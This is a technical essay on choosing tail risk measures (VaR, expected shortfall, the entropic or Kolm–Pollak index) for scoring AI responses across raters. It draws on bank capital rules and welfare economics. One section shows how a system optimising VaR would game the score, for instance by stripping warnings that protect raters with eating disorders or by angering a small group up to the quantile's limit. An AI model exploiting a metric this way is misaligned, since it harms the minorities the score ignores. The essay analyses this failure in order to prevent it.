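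Cost is one reason for the slow progress. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimated that the March proposal would raise market risk capital by about 30% under the current mix of models and standardised calculations, or by about 89% if every bank used only the standardised approach. ISDA is the derivatives industry's trade association, and its study used data from the eight US banks that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. The regulators' own estimates, which Debevoise reproduces, show market risk-weighted assets rising from $453 billion to $546 billion, or about 21%. Since the Committee set ES at 97.5% to match the old VaR, most of these increases probably come from other parts of the reform.

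### What an optimiser does with a quantile

The argument about incentives applies to any system that selects or trains responses by their VaR. Suppose A is a reply about dieting with a paragraph of warnings. Of the ten raters who gave it a 4, five found the warnings patronising. The other five have had eating disorders and found the reply upsetting even with the warnings. Deleting the paragraph lowers the loss from 4 to 2 for the raters who felt patronised and raises it from 4 to 10 for those who have had eating disorders. VaR at 0.95 falls from 4 to 2, so the edit looks like a large improvement by that measure, even though the mean rises from 2.20 to 2.40 and ES rises from 4 to 10.

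A system that tries many rewrites will tend to go right up to the limit. Suppose bolder wording infuriates some raters, who each give a loss of 10, but pleases the rest, whose losses each start at 3 and fall by 0.05 for every furious rater.

| Furious raters | Loss of everyone else | Mean | VaR (α = 0.95) | ES (α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.85 | 7.14 |
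| 5 | 2.75 | 3.11 | 2.75 | 10.00 |
| 6 | 2.70 | 3.14 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

A system that minimises the mean or ES chooses the mild wording, while one that minimises VaR chooses the wording that infuriates exactly five people in exchange for a quarter-point gain for the others.

VaR does better when bolder wording benefits the other raters more. If each furious rater lowers everyone else's loss by 0.2 points, the mean keeps falling until 15 raters are furious and everyone else is at 0. Minimizing VaR still leaves only five furious, so it protects some raters whom minimizing the mean would not. Minimizing ES would again select the mild wording. In both cases VaR works like a quota, because it strictly limits how many people a response may anger but adds no penalty for angering people up to that limit.

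The same people can fill the quota every time. When the same four raters were angry at all 25 prompts, ES calculated on each rater's average loss was 8.2, but VaR calculated on those averages is 1. A group that makes up less than 5% of the raters can be furious at everything a model writes without affecting the score. Two such groups of four cannot both be furious at one response, because eight raters exceed the quota, but a system can anger them in turn. (This is also how VaR comes to violate subadditivity.)

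VaR is also an awkward training target because a system that learns from small improvements may get no credit for them. If an edit to A lowers dissatisfaction from 4 to 2 for four of its ten dissatisfied raters, VaR stays at 4. It falls to 2 only when a fifth rater's dissatisfaction drops as well.

All this follows from the formula, but how often a real system would find such edits depends on whether suitable trade-offs exist and how well the system can predict who will be angry. The system could find them without any intention to harm anyone, because the score includes no penalty for the harm. A developer who likes VaR's plain guarantee can still publish it, but should optimise a different measure.

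### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank's possible losses all fall on one balance sheet. Its tail consists of bad ten-day periods that may never happen, and the owners who bear those losses also collect the profits from good periods. A quantile also has a natural meaning for a bank. If its capital equals its ten-day VaR at 99%, losses should exhaust that capital in about 1% of ten-day periods. Someone who cared only about whether the bank survived would not need to know how far losses exceeded its capital, but its creditors would.

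The four people in B's tail are already angry. The 96 contented raters do not compensate them, and no reserve absorbs their losses. This makes it harder to justify leaving them out of the score, but it does not show that ES is the right way to include them. Bank regulators did not have to decide how much four people's fury should count against the mild boredom of 90 others, which is a question of fairness.

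The Basel Committee also blamed other weaknesses, including models that relied on recent, calm data and the assumption that banks could sell or hedge any position within ten days, so the crisis doesn't isolate the effect of using VaR instead of ES. The Committee's 2013 proposals also allowed for longer periods to exit illiquid positions, limited the credit that banks could take for diversification, and required each trading desk to qualify separately to use models.

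The adjustment for market stress shows how much these other changes could matter. Banks often lack old data for some of the prices and rates in their models, so the Committee let them calculate ES for a past crisis from a reduced set. They then scale the result up:

ES for capital = ES in the stress period (reduced set) × current ES (full set) / current ES (reduced set)

If those three figures are $80 million, $50 million and $40 million, the result is $100 million, twice the current ES. For a normal distribution, ES at 97.5% differs from VaR at 99% by less than 1%.

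## What the coherence axioms require when the losses fall on people

*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2015) reports that many financial institutions have replaced VaR with ES because ES is coherent and VaR sometimes is not. The usual reasons for wanting coherence concern a single firm's losses, so each axiom needs a reason that still holds when the losses fall on separate people. Welfare economists have their own axioms for comparing how income or pollution is distributed across a population, and these favour the entropic measure over ES.

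### The four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have. Let X and Y be two columns of losses from the same raters, and let R be the measure. In terms of losses, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if no rater has a higher loss in X than in Y, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
- Translation invariance: R(X + a) = R(X) + a, where a is the same number for every rater.
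- Positive homogeneity: R(h × X) = h × R(X) for any h of zero or more.
- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y).

X + Y is each rater's total loss over two turns of a conversation, or over two features of a response, such as tone and accuracy.

Monotonicity still makes sense when the losses fall on people, since a response that nobody likes less than another should not get a worse score. But it is weak, because it lets the score stay the same when people gain. If 90 of B's contented raters each drop from a loss of 1 to 0, the mean falls by 0.9 but neither VaR nor ES changes. The entropic measure at θ = 1 falls by only 0.002.

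For a bank, the measure is an amount of capital, so translation invariance requires that adding a dollar of cash to a position lower the requirement by a dollar. This reason for the axiom does not apply to raters, because no such payment cancels a rater's anger. The axiom still matters for measurement, because the ranking of responses should not depend on whether the scale starts at 0 or 1, or on a slow website that makes everyone a point more annoyed.

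Positive homogeneity requires the score to double when every rater's loss doubles. The score should double if the numbers changed only because the unit did. But if every rater suffers twice as much, whether the situation is exactly twice as bad is an ethical question.

The mean, VaR, ES and the entropic measure also depend only on the distribution of losses, a property that is not among the four axioms. This is useful in finance because, as Emmer and colleagues point out, an analyst can estimate such measures from loss data alone. When the losses fall on people, it means that swapping two raters' losses leaves the score unchanged, so no rater counts for more than another.

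### Adding up a rater's losses over two turns

Suppose that one turn of a conversation gives four of 100 raters a loss of 10 and the other 96 no loss. A second turn also gives four raters a loss of 10, either the same four or four different ones. The scores for the two turns together use each rater's total loss.

| Measure | One turn | Both turns, different four | Both turns, same four |
|---|---|---|---|
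| Mean | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| VaR (α = 0.95) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| ES (α = 0.95) | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Entropic measure (θ = 1) | 6.78 | 7.47 | 16.78 |

VaR breaks subadditivity in the middle column, where 0 + 0 is less than 10. Four angry raters fit within the 5% that VaR leaves out, but eight do not. ES satisfies the axiom, since 10 is less than 8 + 8.

In a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath complained that VaR can discourage diversification and does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities. The second complaint also applies to raters. A developer might make one team responsible for tone and another for accuracy, and require each to keep its own score below 3. With ES, subadditivity guarantees that the score for the two features together is below 6. VaR gives no such guarantee. It can also mislead a developer who checks a conversation turn by turn. If each of 25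 turns infuriates a different four of the 100 raters, VaR is 0 on every turn even though every rater has been furious once.

Diversification means something different when the losses fall on people. A bank that holds two different positions is safer because a gain on one can offset a loss on the other in the same account. On a scale that starts at 0, a second turn can never offset the loss from the first. ES is lower when the two turns hurt different groups of four than when they hurt the same four, because the same total harm is spread over more people. It is reasonable to prefer eight people each hurt once to four people each hurt twice, but that preference is egalitarian, and the financial argument for subadditivity does not support it. Someone who thinks the number of people harmed matters most could prefer the reverse, which is how VaR ranks the two cases here.

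When the same raters are worst off both times, ES for the pair is exactly the sum of the two scores. This property, comonotonic additivity, applies when two losses rise and fall together. Emmer and colleagues find it intuitive that a measure should give no credit for diversification in that case. VaR also has the property, but expectiles, a coherent alternative that is easier to predict, do not. When the same four raters fare badly in both turns, the entropic measure adds a penalty, scoring the pair at 16.78, which is more than twice the 6.78 for a single turn.

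### Convexity, and why the entropic measure is not coherent

The entropic measure is not coherent because it violates two coherence axioms. Doubling every loss raises the score from 6.78 to 16.78, which is more than double, so the measure violates positive homogeneity. Adding a turn to an identical turn also doubles every loss, so the same increase violates subadditivity.

It does satisfy a weaker axiom. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, extended the theory to convex measures, which keep monotonicity and translation invariance but replace the other two axioms with convexity:

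R(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λR(X) + (1 − λ)R(Y), for any λ between 0 and 1

In Follmer and Schied's survey, *Convex and coherent risk measures*, λ is the fraction of an investor's resources that goes into one strategy, and the rest goes into another. Convexity means that diversifying cannot raise the risk above the weighted average of the two strategies' risks. Pinelis (2013) notes in *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles* that convexity and subadditivity are equivalent for positively homogeneous measures. Setting λ = ½ in the convexity inequality and doubling both sides gives subadditivity.

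For raters, λ is the fraction of the time that a system uses one of two responses. If a system alternates between two responses that each anger a different group of four people, those eight raters each have an average loss of 5. ES falls from 8 to 5 and the entropic measure at θ = 1 falls from 6.78 to 2.55, while VaR rises from 0 to 5. ES and the entropic measure fall only if every rater sees both responses. If half of each group sees one response and half sees the other, four people still have a loss of 10 and ES is still 8. Convexity therefore gives no reason to expect that randomly assigning users to different versions of a model will lower the score.

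Because the entropic measure is not homogeneous, its ranking can also depend on whether the analyst uses the raters' totals or their averages. For a conversation of n turns, the entropic measure of the totals at a given θ equals n times the entropic measure of the averages at n × θ. An analyst who applies θ = 1 to totals over 25 turns is therefore using θ = 25 on the averages, which comes close to scoring the single worst-off rater. The ES ranking is the same for totals and averages.

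It is less clear whether the failure is also an ethical fault. A second injury to the same person may well be worse than a first injury to someone else, and positive homogeneity prevents a score from reflecting this when a turn simply repeats.

### The entropic measure in welfare economics

Economists who study inequality arrived at the same formula independently. Their "equally distributed equivalent" is the loss that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as bad as the actual distribution. One version, the Kolm–Pollak equivalent, is −(1/κ) times the logarithm of the mean of exp(−κ × outcome). For harmful outcomes κ is negative, and writing θ for −κ gives the entropic measure. B's score of 6.78 therefore means that, at θ = 1, B is as bad as a response to which all 100 raters give a loss of 6.78. Most people would probably find that too harsh on B, but their objection would be to setting θ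 = 1, not to the formula.

Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, list the properties that lead to this equivalent. They wrote the paper at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to judge whether pollution falls too heavily on some communities. Restated for losses, the properties are:

- Transfer principle: moving loss from a worse-off person to a better-off one, without making the second the worse off of the two, does not worsen the score.
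- Diminishing transfers: such a move matters more between two badly off people than between two well-off people the same distance apart.
- Welfare independence: a trade-off between two people does not depend on the loss of a third person whom it does not affect.
- Impartiality: only the losses matter, and not whose they are.
- Consistency in aggregation: scoring each group and then combining the group scores gives the same result as scoring everyone together.
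- Unlimited domain: the measure works for any real numbers, including negative ones.

Only two families of indexes satisfy the first four properties and stay the same under either a change of unit or a shift of the scale: the Kolm–Pollak index and the Atkinson index, which is common in studies of income. Both also satisfy the fifth property, but only Kolm–Pollak satisfies the sixth.

Even when every loss is positive, putting losses into the Atkinson index's income formula gives the most weight to the best-off people, because the formula is meant for incomes, where higher is better. The entropic measure has the same problem if θ has the wrong sign, which gives B a score of 1.04 instead of 6.78. As a quick check, the score should never be below the mean.

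Sheriff and Maguire correct the Atkinson formula for harms, which turns it into a power mean, such as the square root of the mean squared loss. This version is positively homogeneous but not translation invariant. On the original ratings, A scores 2.28 and B scores 2.23, so B is slightly better. If the lowest option on the form were 1, an analyst might subtract 1 from every loss. A would then score 1.34 and B 1.80, which makes A better even though nobody's opinion has changed.

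Cox (2012), in *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks*, argued that applying these indexes to health risks is neither logically coherent nor necessarily ethically desirable. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, accept some of this criticism. They agree that it is unsatisfactory for a relative index to treat mortality risks of 0.001 and 0.0002 as being as unequal as risks of 1 and 0.2. The Kolm–Pollak equivalent avoids this problem because it depends on absolute differences. It also ranks distributions the same way whether the analyst measures a harm or the complementary good, such as the risk of death or the chance of survival. For ratings, losses and satisfaction scores therefore give the same ranking.

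The formula already has practical uses. Sheriff and Maguire applied equally distributed equivalents to cancer risk from formaldehyde in pressed wood. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States*, used the Kolm–Pollak version to score residents' distance from a supermarket in the 500 largest US cities. They also chose sites for five new supermarkets in Miami, first by minimising the average distance and then by minimising the Kolm–Pollak equivalent. The second set of sites did more for the people with the worst access, while the average and median distances were nearly the same. If AI responses offer similar trade-offs, using a tail score might leave the average rater only slightly worse off, but the supermarket results don't show whether they do. An earlier assessment, *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory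 Environmental Justice Analysis*, described the index as the most promising for harmful outcomes but named its unfamiliarity to policymakers and the public as an obstacle. It also called for research on how large the aversion parameter should be.

### Moving loss from one rater to another

Of these measures, only VaR violates the transfer principle. If we move 2 units of loss from one of B's furious raters to two contented ones, 1 unit each, the column has three losses of 10, one of 8, two of 2 and 94 of 1. The mean is still 1.36. VaR gets worse, rising from 1 to 2, because the 95th-smallest loss now belongs to one of the two raters who took on an extra unit. ES falls from 8.2 to 8.0, and the entropic measure at θ = 1 falls from 6.78 to 6.54.

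ES never gets worse after a transfer of this kind, but it often does not improve. A transfer between two raters who are both inside the tail, or both outside it, leaves ES unchanged, so B and C tie. Pinelis gives a similar example with two investments and counts this insensitivity as a weakness of ES.

Pinelis's remedy stays within the coherent measures. Royset's formula builds ES from the average excess over VaR, and any other threshold t in place of VaR would give the same or a higher result. One of Pinelis's alternatives squares the excess before averaging, and takes the smallest value, over all t, of

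t + square root of [(mean of max(0, loss − t)²) / (1 − α)]

At α = 0.95, this measure gives 4 for A, 9.05 for B and 8.2 for C. It is coherent, and it ranks C ahead of B, whereas ES ties them. So someone who wants coherence but dislikes that tie does not have to switch to the entropic measure.

The entropic measure improves after every such transfer and also satisfies the principle of diminishing transfers. At θ = 1, moving a unit of loss from a rater at 10 to one at 8 reduces the average inside the logarithm about 400 times as much as moving a unit from a rater at 4 to one at 2. This gives very strong priority to the worst-off, and it depends on one rater's 10 meaning the same as another's. The analysis of inequality in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2025) likewise requires a measure of advantage that is comparable between people.

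### When one group's score improves

Developers often want scores for separate groups of users, but the overall ES can get worse even when one group's ES improves and everyone else's losses stay the same. Suppose there are two groups of 50 raters, and nobody in the second group has any loss. In the first group, one rater has a loss of 10 and the rest have none. The worst 5% of that group is 2.5 people, so its ES is 10/2.5 = 4. The worst 5% of all 100 raters is five people, so the overall ES is 10/5 = 2. A new response gives five people in the first group a loss of 3 and everyone else no loss. The group's ES falls to 3, but the overall ES rises to 3.

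The conflict arises because the group's tail holds 2.5 people and the overall tail holds five, so only the overall score fully counts the additional unhappy people. The group's VaR and the overall VaR can conflict in the same way. If three people in the first group have a loss of 5, the group's VaR is 5 and the overall VaR is 0. If ten people have a loss of 4 instead, the group's VaR improves from 5 to 4 while the overall VaR worsens from 0 to 4.

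With the mean this can't happen, and neither can it with the entropic measure, whose group scores combine by the same formula that produced them:

overall score = (1/θ) × log[sum over groups of (group's share × exp(θ × group's score))]

Suppose B's four furious raters belong to a group of ten. At θ = 1 that group scores 9.08 and the other 90 raters score 1, and the formula combines these into an overall score of 6.78. The group scores for ES do not determine the overall ES, because they are 10 and 1 whether four of the ten raters are furious or only one, while the overall ES is 8.2 with four and 2.8 with one.

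ES also violates welfare independence. Suppose a developer must choose between a response that gives Ann and Bob a loss of 5 each and one that gives Ann 7 and Bob 2. If the other 98 raters have no loss either way, ES is 2.0 for the first response and 1.8 for the second, so ES ranks the second better. If four of the others have a loss of 10 either way, ES is 9.0 for the first response and 9.4 for the second, so ES ranks the first better. The choice doesn't affect these four raters, but their losses reverse the ranking because they fill four of the five places in the tail, so ES counts Ann's loss and ignores Bob's. The mean ranks the second response better in both cases, and the entropic measure at θ = 1 ranks the first better in both.

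This is a good reason to prefer the entropic measure to ES when comparing groups. It matters less to someone who needs only one overall score per response, although the Ann and Bob problem can still arise in that case.

### Harsanyi's argument for the plain average

Some researchers think the average is the right target and that tail measures need special justification. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim to align language models with the population's average utility, and cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

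The theorem assumes that each person and an impartial planner rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is. The planner's utility then depends only on people's utilities. Mixing two prospects by a coin toss averages each person's utility and also the planner's. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities has this property for every possible mix, so the planner's utility must be such a sum. If nobody counts for more than anyone else, the weights are equal and the planner maximises average utility.

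Harsanyi had reached the same conclusion in 1953 by a more intuitive route, which philosophers know from John Rawls as the veil of ignorance. If you choose a response without knowing which of the 100 raters you will be, with an equal chance of being each, your expected utility is the average of theirs. Sheriff and Maguire use the same device to derive the Kolm–Pollak equivalent. The veil is also the best link between the two fields, because it turns a distribution of losses across people into a gamble for one person, so financial arguments about risk apply again.

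The argument counts against VaR and ES more than against the entropic measure. The choice between Ann and Bob depended on people it did not affect, which cannot happen if the planner adds up utilities, however the analyst converts losses into utilities. The entropic measure ranks responses by the average of exp(θ × loss), so it agrees with Harsanyi if that expression is each person's true disutility. The plain mean agrees with him if each person's true disutility is the loss itself.

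Raters could help settle which is closer. At θ = 1, someone behind the veil would accept a sure loss of up to 6.78 to avoid a 4% chance of a loss of 10. Few people are that cautious. At θ = 0.1 they would accept up to 0.66, which seems much more plausible, though under the plain mean the limit would be 0.4. Also, if a score of 10 covers everything from an insult to a serious injury, the ratings understate the worst harms, which favours a measure that gives high losses extra weight.

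Even without a tail measure, a plain average protects an intense minority better than common training methods do. In one example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer an option by 1 unit of utility, while the other 30% strongly oppose it. If they oppose it by 4 units, the average is −0.5 and the option should lose, but the usual way of fitting a reward model to comparisons still favours it.

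### Egalitarian replies

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether Harsanyi's utilities measure well-being. These utilities represent a person's choices between gambles, and the theorem does not show that they also measure that person's well-being. A planner could accept all of people's preferences about risks to themselves and still give extra weight to those who are badly off. On this view, raters' caution about their own losses does not determine θ, because θ also reflects a judgment about fairness between people.

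Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility to the planner. Tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets a benefit seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but the planner's average is the same either way. A similar complaint applies to using the mean for the 25 B-type responses, because it is the same whether or not the anger rotates among raters. ES on each rater's average loss does change.

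Rawls rejected the assumption of equal odds behind the veil and gave priority to the worst-off. Taken literally, that priority means scoring a response by its highest loss, which is the limit of the entropic measure as θ grows. One careless or hostile rater could then veto any response, so few developers would want to use this score.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano look instead at how much one person may lose for the sake of others. Suppose two people start with the same income and one becomes richer without limit. The plain sum allows the other to lose everything. The Kolm–Pollak formula limits that person's loss to log(2) divided by the aversion parameter, or to their whole income if it was below that amount. When the formula is applied to raters' losses, the cap is log(2)/θ, which is 0.69 points at θ = 1. If 99 raters gain at the expense of one, the cap rises to log(100)/θ, or 4.6 points at the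 same θ.

ES does less well on this test. Suppose all 100 raters have a loss of 5, and a change to the response gives one rater a loss of 10 and everyone else 0. ES falls from 5 to 2, so the change counts as an improvement even though it sacrifices that rater completely. The entropic measure at θ = 1 rises from 5 to 5.40, so the change counts as worse. But at θ = 0.1, where the attitude to gambles looked plausible, the cap for one rater against 99 is 46 points, which gives no protection on a 10-point scale. A single θ may not satisfy both intuitions. Fleurbaey and Zambrano also consider it a serious disadvantage of the formula that people who start with little can still lose everything, and raters whose loss is already close to 10 are in the same position.

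None of these replies proves that a tail measure is right, but the average is not a neutral default either. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that optimising an unweighted average means choosing how benefits should be distributed. They propose that a planner choose the weights openly, for example to favour a disadvantaged group. Those weights depend on who people are, whereas a tail measure weights people only by how much they dislike the response.

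### Choosing between the two sets of axioms

No useful tail measure can fully satisfy both lists. Sheriff and Maguire derive the Kolm–Pollak formula from strict sensitivity to each person's loss, the transfer principle, separability between groups and translation invariance. Within that family, positive homogeneity holds only at the two extremes, the mean and the single worst loss. A developer who wants something in between must give up either coherence or consistency between groups. Coherence is more useful for setting limits on separate turns or features, and consistency for comparing groups of people.

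In the table, the entropic measure has a θ above 0 and ES has a tail of several raters.

| Property | Mean | VaR | ES | Entropic measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive homogeneity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subadditivity | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Convexity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comonotonic additivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
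| Improves whenever one rater gains and nobody loses | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Never worsens after a transfer from worse-off to better-off | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always improves after such a transfer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Welfare independence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Improves whenever one group's score improves and other losses stay the same | Yes | No | No | Yes |

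## Setting the tail level or the aversion parameter

ES and the entropic measure can each rank A and B either way, depending on the parameter. ES ranks B higher at α = 0.80, and the two responses tie at 3.25 at α = 0.84, where the tail holds 16 raters. At α = 0.90, ES averages the ten worst losses and ranks A higher, with 4.0 against 4.6 for B. The entropic measure ranks B higher at θ = 0.26 and A higher at θ = 0.27. A developer who chooses a measure carefully but copies the parameter from someone else's code therefore leaves much of the decision to that person.

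### The tail level as the size of a minority

ES at level α is the highest mean loss of any subgroup that holds at least a share 1 − α of the raters. With 100 raters and α = 0.95, such a subgroup has at least five members. Its mean loss cannot exceed the mean of its own five highest losses, which cannot exceed the mean of the five highest losses among all 100 raters. That last mean is ES at 0.95, and the five worst-off raters reach it because they are themselves a large enough subgroup.

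A's ES of 4 therefore guarantees that no group of five or more raters has a mean loss above 4. The guarantee covers women over 60, people who have had eating disorders, and groups nobody has thought to name. A developer who checked groups one by one would need to know in advance which ones mattered and who belonged to them.

The guarantee does not extend to smaller groups. B's four furious raters average 10, which is above B's ES of 8.2 at α = 0.95. At α = 0.96, those four raters make up the whole tail, so ES is 10.

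When the tail includes a fraction of a rater, ES can exceed the average loss of every group at least as large as the tail. In the earlier example with 25 raters, the two highest losses were 10 and 4 and the exact ES was 8.8. The smallest group that makes up at least 5% of that panel has two people, and the worst pair averages only 7. Löhr and colleagues give a definition that holds in every case, in which ES is the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the raters if no rater's weight grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − α). That limit is 20 at α = 0.95 and 5 at α = 0.80.

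This version is useful when the panel may not match the users. If correcting the mismatch would multiply each rater's weight by at most 20, the average loss among users is at most ES at 0.95, even if the developer doesn't know the right weights.

### Fairness without group labels

Machine learning researchers have used the same idea to protect minorities whose members they cannot identify. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies systems that retrain on data from their own users. A speech recogniser that minimises average error does worse on rare accents. Some people with those accents stop using it, so the next version has less data from them and does even worse.

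They simulated this with two groups that each gained 1,000 new users per round and lost users in proportion to the errors those users encountered. With ordinary training, one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds in most runs, while their method kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when a minority made up only 1% of the users, the classifier was still right for 75% of them.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method on people, using an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand participants each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers then simulated how the user base would change over time. For the minority dialect, their method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users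 retained from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the majority dialect. Participants were assigned a dialect they did not necessarily speak, so the trial measured how well the system handled each kind of tweet.

The feedback loop also affects the choice of α, because a panel recruited from current users omits people who have already left. A group's share of the panel may therefore be smaller than its share of the people the product was meant to serve.

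Instead of ES, Hashimoto and colleagues used the highest average loss under any reweighting of the raters within a fixed chi-square distance of the original weights. This distance is the average of (new weight / original weight − 1)². They set its limit at (1/p − 1)², where p is the share of the smallest group that must count. For p = 5%, the limit is 361.

That limit is too loose for a small rating table. Moving all the weight to one rater out of 100 is a distance of only 99, so the measure would return the highest loss in the column. A limit of 1/p − 1, or 19, is enough to cover every group of at least 5%. With that limit, the measure is the same as Pinelis's squared-excess alternative to ES, which scores B at 9.05. The looser limit isn't a problem with hundreds of thousands of tweets, because putting all the weight on one tweet would take a distance of hundreds of thousands.

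*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits the subgroup reading of ES to Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*. Their definition, however, averages the losses within each named group and then takes ES over the group averages, so it needs group labels unless every person is a separate group. As α approaches 1, the score becomes the average loss of the worst-off group, which they link to Rawls, and as α approaches 0, it becomes the overall average, which they link to Harsanyi.

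ES over groups and ES over individuals can differ greatly. Suppose the 100 raters belong to ten groups of ten, and B's four furious raters are in the same group. That group averages 4.6, so at α = 0.90 ES over groups is 4.6, the same as ES over individuals. If the four are in different groups, each of those groups averages 1.9, so ES over groups falls to 1.9 while ES over individuals stays at 4.6. A high ES over individuals is therefore not evidence that any recognisable community is unhappy. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, which can improve results for the unluckiest members of a group that is doing well on average. They consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans or criminal justice, and warn that an adversary's data can look like a minority's.

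Williamson and Menon trained classifiers at nine levels of α from 0.1 to 0.9, on synthetic data and on a standard public dataset with gender as the group label. Raising α reduced overall accuracy and narrowed the gap between the groups. The results were competitive with an existing fairness method, but they do not identify a best level, which depends on how much accuracy one would give up for a smaller gap. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies ES to the fairness gaps of many named groups, which is more lenient than judging a model by its largest gap.

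### The aversion parameter as a price on reweighting

The entropic measure also comes from a worst reweighting of the raters, as Zou and colleagues proved, but with a penalty that depends on θ instead of a fixed limit. A short derivation shows why. Let q₁ to qₙ be new weights that add up to 1. The measure is the highest possible value of

(q₁L₁ + … + qₙLₙ) − (1/θ) × [q₁ log(nq₁) + … + qₙ log(nqₙ)]

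The expression in square brackets is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the new weights and equal ones. To find the maximum, define a set of weights w in which each rater's weight is proportional to exp(θ × loss):

wᵢ = exp(θLᵢ) / [exp(θL₁) + … + exp(θLₙ)]

Substituting these into the first expression turns it into

entropic measure − (1/θ) × (relative entropy between q and w)

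Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of weights are the same. The maximum is therefore the entropic measure, and the weights that produce it are w.

The weight wᵢ is also the rate at which the score falls as rater i's loss falls, so θ determines how much more an improvement counts when it goes to a rater with a higher loss. Each additional point of loss multiplies a rater's weight by exp(θ). At θ = 0.1, a small improvement for a rater with a loss of 10 counts 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for a rater with a loss of 1. It counts about 11 times as much at the θ where the ranking of A and B reverses, and about 8,100 times as much at θ = 1.

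The entropic measure also limits the losses of unnamed groups. Moving all the weight to a group with share s produces a relative entropy of log(1/s), so

group's mean loss ≤ entropic measure + (1/θ) × log(1/s)

Unlike ES, this bound covers groups of every size, though it is looser for smaller ones. At θ = 1, the average for a group of 5% can exceed the score by at most 3.0 points, and the average for a group of 1% by at most 4.6. At θ = 0.3, the limit for a group of 5% rises to about 10 points, so on a 10-point scale the bound does not constrain that group's average.

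### Very small and very large values of θ

For small θ, the entropic measure is approximately

mean + (θ/2) × variance

This approximation comes from replacing exp(θL) with 1 + θL + θ²L²/2 and log(1 + x) with x − x²/2, then dropping higher powers of θ. The variance is 0.36 for A and 3.11 for B. At θ = 0.1 the approximation gives B a score of 1.52, close to the exact 1.57, but at θ = 1 it gives 2.92 instead of 6.78. It also has A overtaking B at θ = 0.61, more than twice the true value. Like mean plus standard deviation, it treats unusually low losses the same as unusually high ones, and it saves little work over the exact formula.

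For large θ, if m of n raters share the highest loss, the score is roughly that loss minus log(n/m)/θ. At θ = 5, this gives 3.54 for A and 9.36 for B. The number of furious raters hardly changes the score at this setting, since B would still score 9.08 with only one.

### Adjusting θ to the rating scale

The tail level is a share of people, so it means the same thing on any rating scale, but θ has to change with the unit of loss. Studies that use the Kolm–Pollak formula often make this adjustment automatically. In their supermarket study, Horton and colleagues start with a number that has no unit, ε, and multiply it by a scale factor calculated from the data. In terms of losses,

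θ = |ε| × (sum of the losses) / (sum of the squared losses)

They set |ε| to 1 and report that applications typically use values between 0.5 and 2.

For the 300 losses of A, B and C together, the scale factor is 0.34. The usual range for |ε| therefore gives θ from 0.17 to 0.68, and the ranking of the three responses changes twice within that range.

| \|ε\| | θ | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
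| 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 1.80 | 1.67 | C, B, A |
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.27 | 2.75 | 2.25 | C, A, B |
| 2 | 0.68 | 2.37 | 5.34 | 3.99 | A, C, B |

The adjustment corrects for units but does not determine how much aversion is right. It can also go wrong if software calculates a new factor for every response. B and C have the same mean, but B's losses are more spread out, so its own factor would be 0.27 and C's would be 0.32, giving the more unequal response the lower aversion. Horton and colleagues avoided this by calculating the factor from residents' current distances to a supermarket and keeping it fixed while they compared new sites. The factor also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every loss lowers it from 0.34 to 0.29, even though the spread of opinions stays the same.

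### Working out a value from judgments

A sensible starting point is the smallest minority that must count. If a group that makes up 2% of users should count in full, α should be at least 0.98, because a lower level averages the group's losses with other people's smaller ones. If that 2% has a loss of 10 and everyone else has a loss of 1, ES is 10 at α = 0.98, but 4.6 at 0.95 and 1.9 at 0.80. The panel also has to be large enough, since 2% of 100 raters is only two people.

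A developer who knows the size of the minority still has to decide how much its anger should weigh against everyone else's mild boredom. The developer can ask people to compare a response with unequal ratings to one that everyone rates the same. The shared rating at which people judge the two equally good is the equally distributed equivalent. *Electric Vehicles Limit Equitable Access to Essential Services During Blackouts* (Essus and Rachunok, 2024) calculates this equivalent for the charge left in Portland households' car batteries after a simulated two-week blackout. The households had an average of 47.3 kWh left, and this uneven distribution scored the same as 43.6 kWh for every household.

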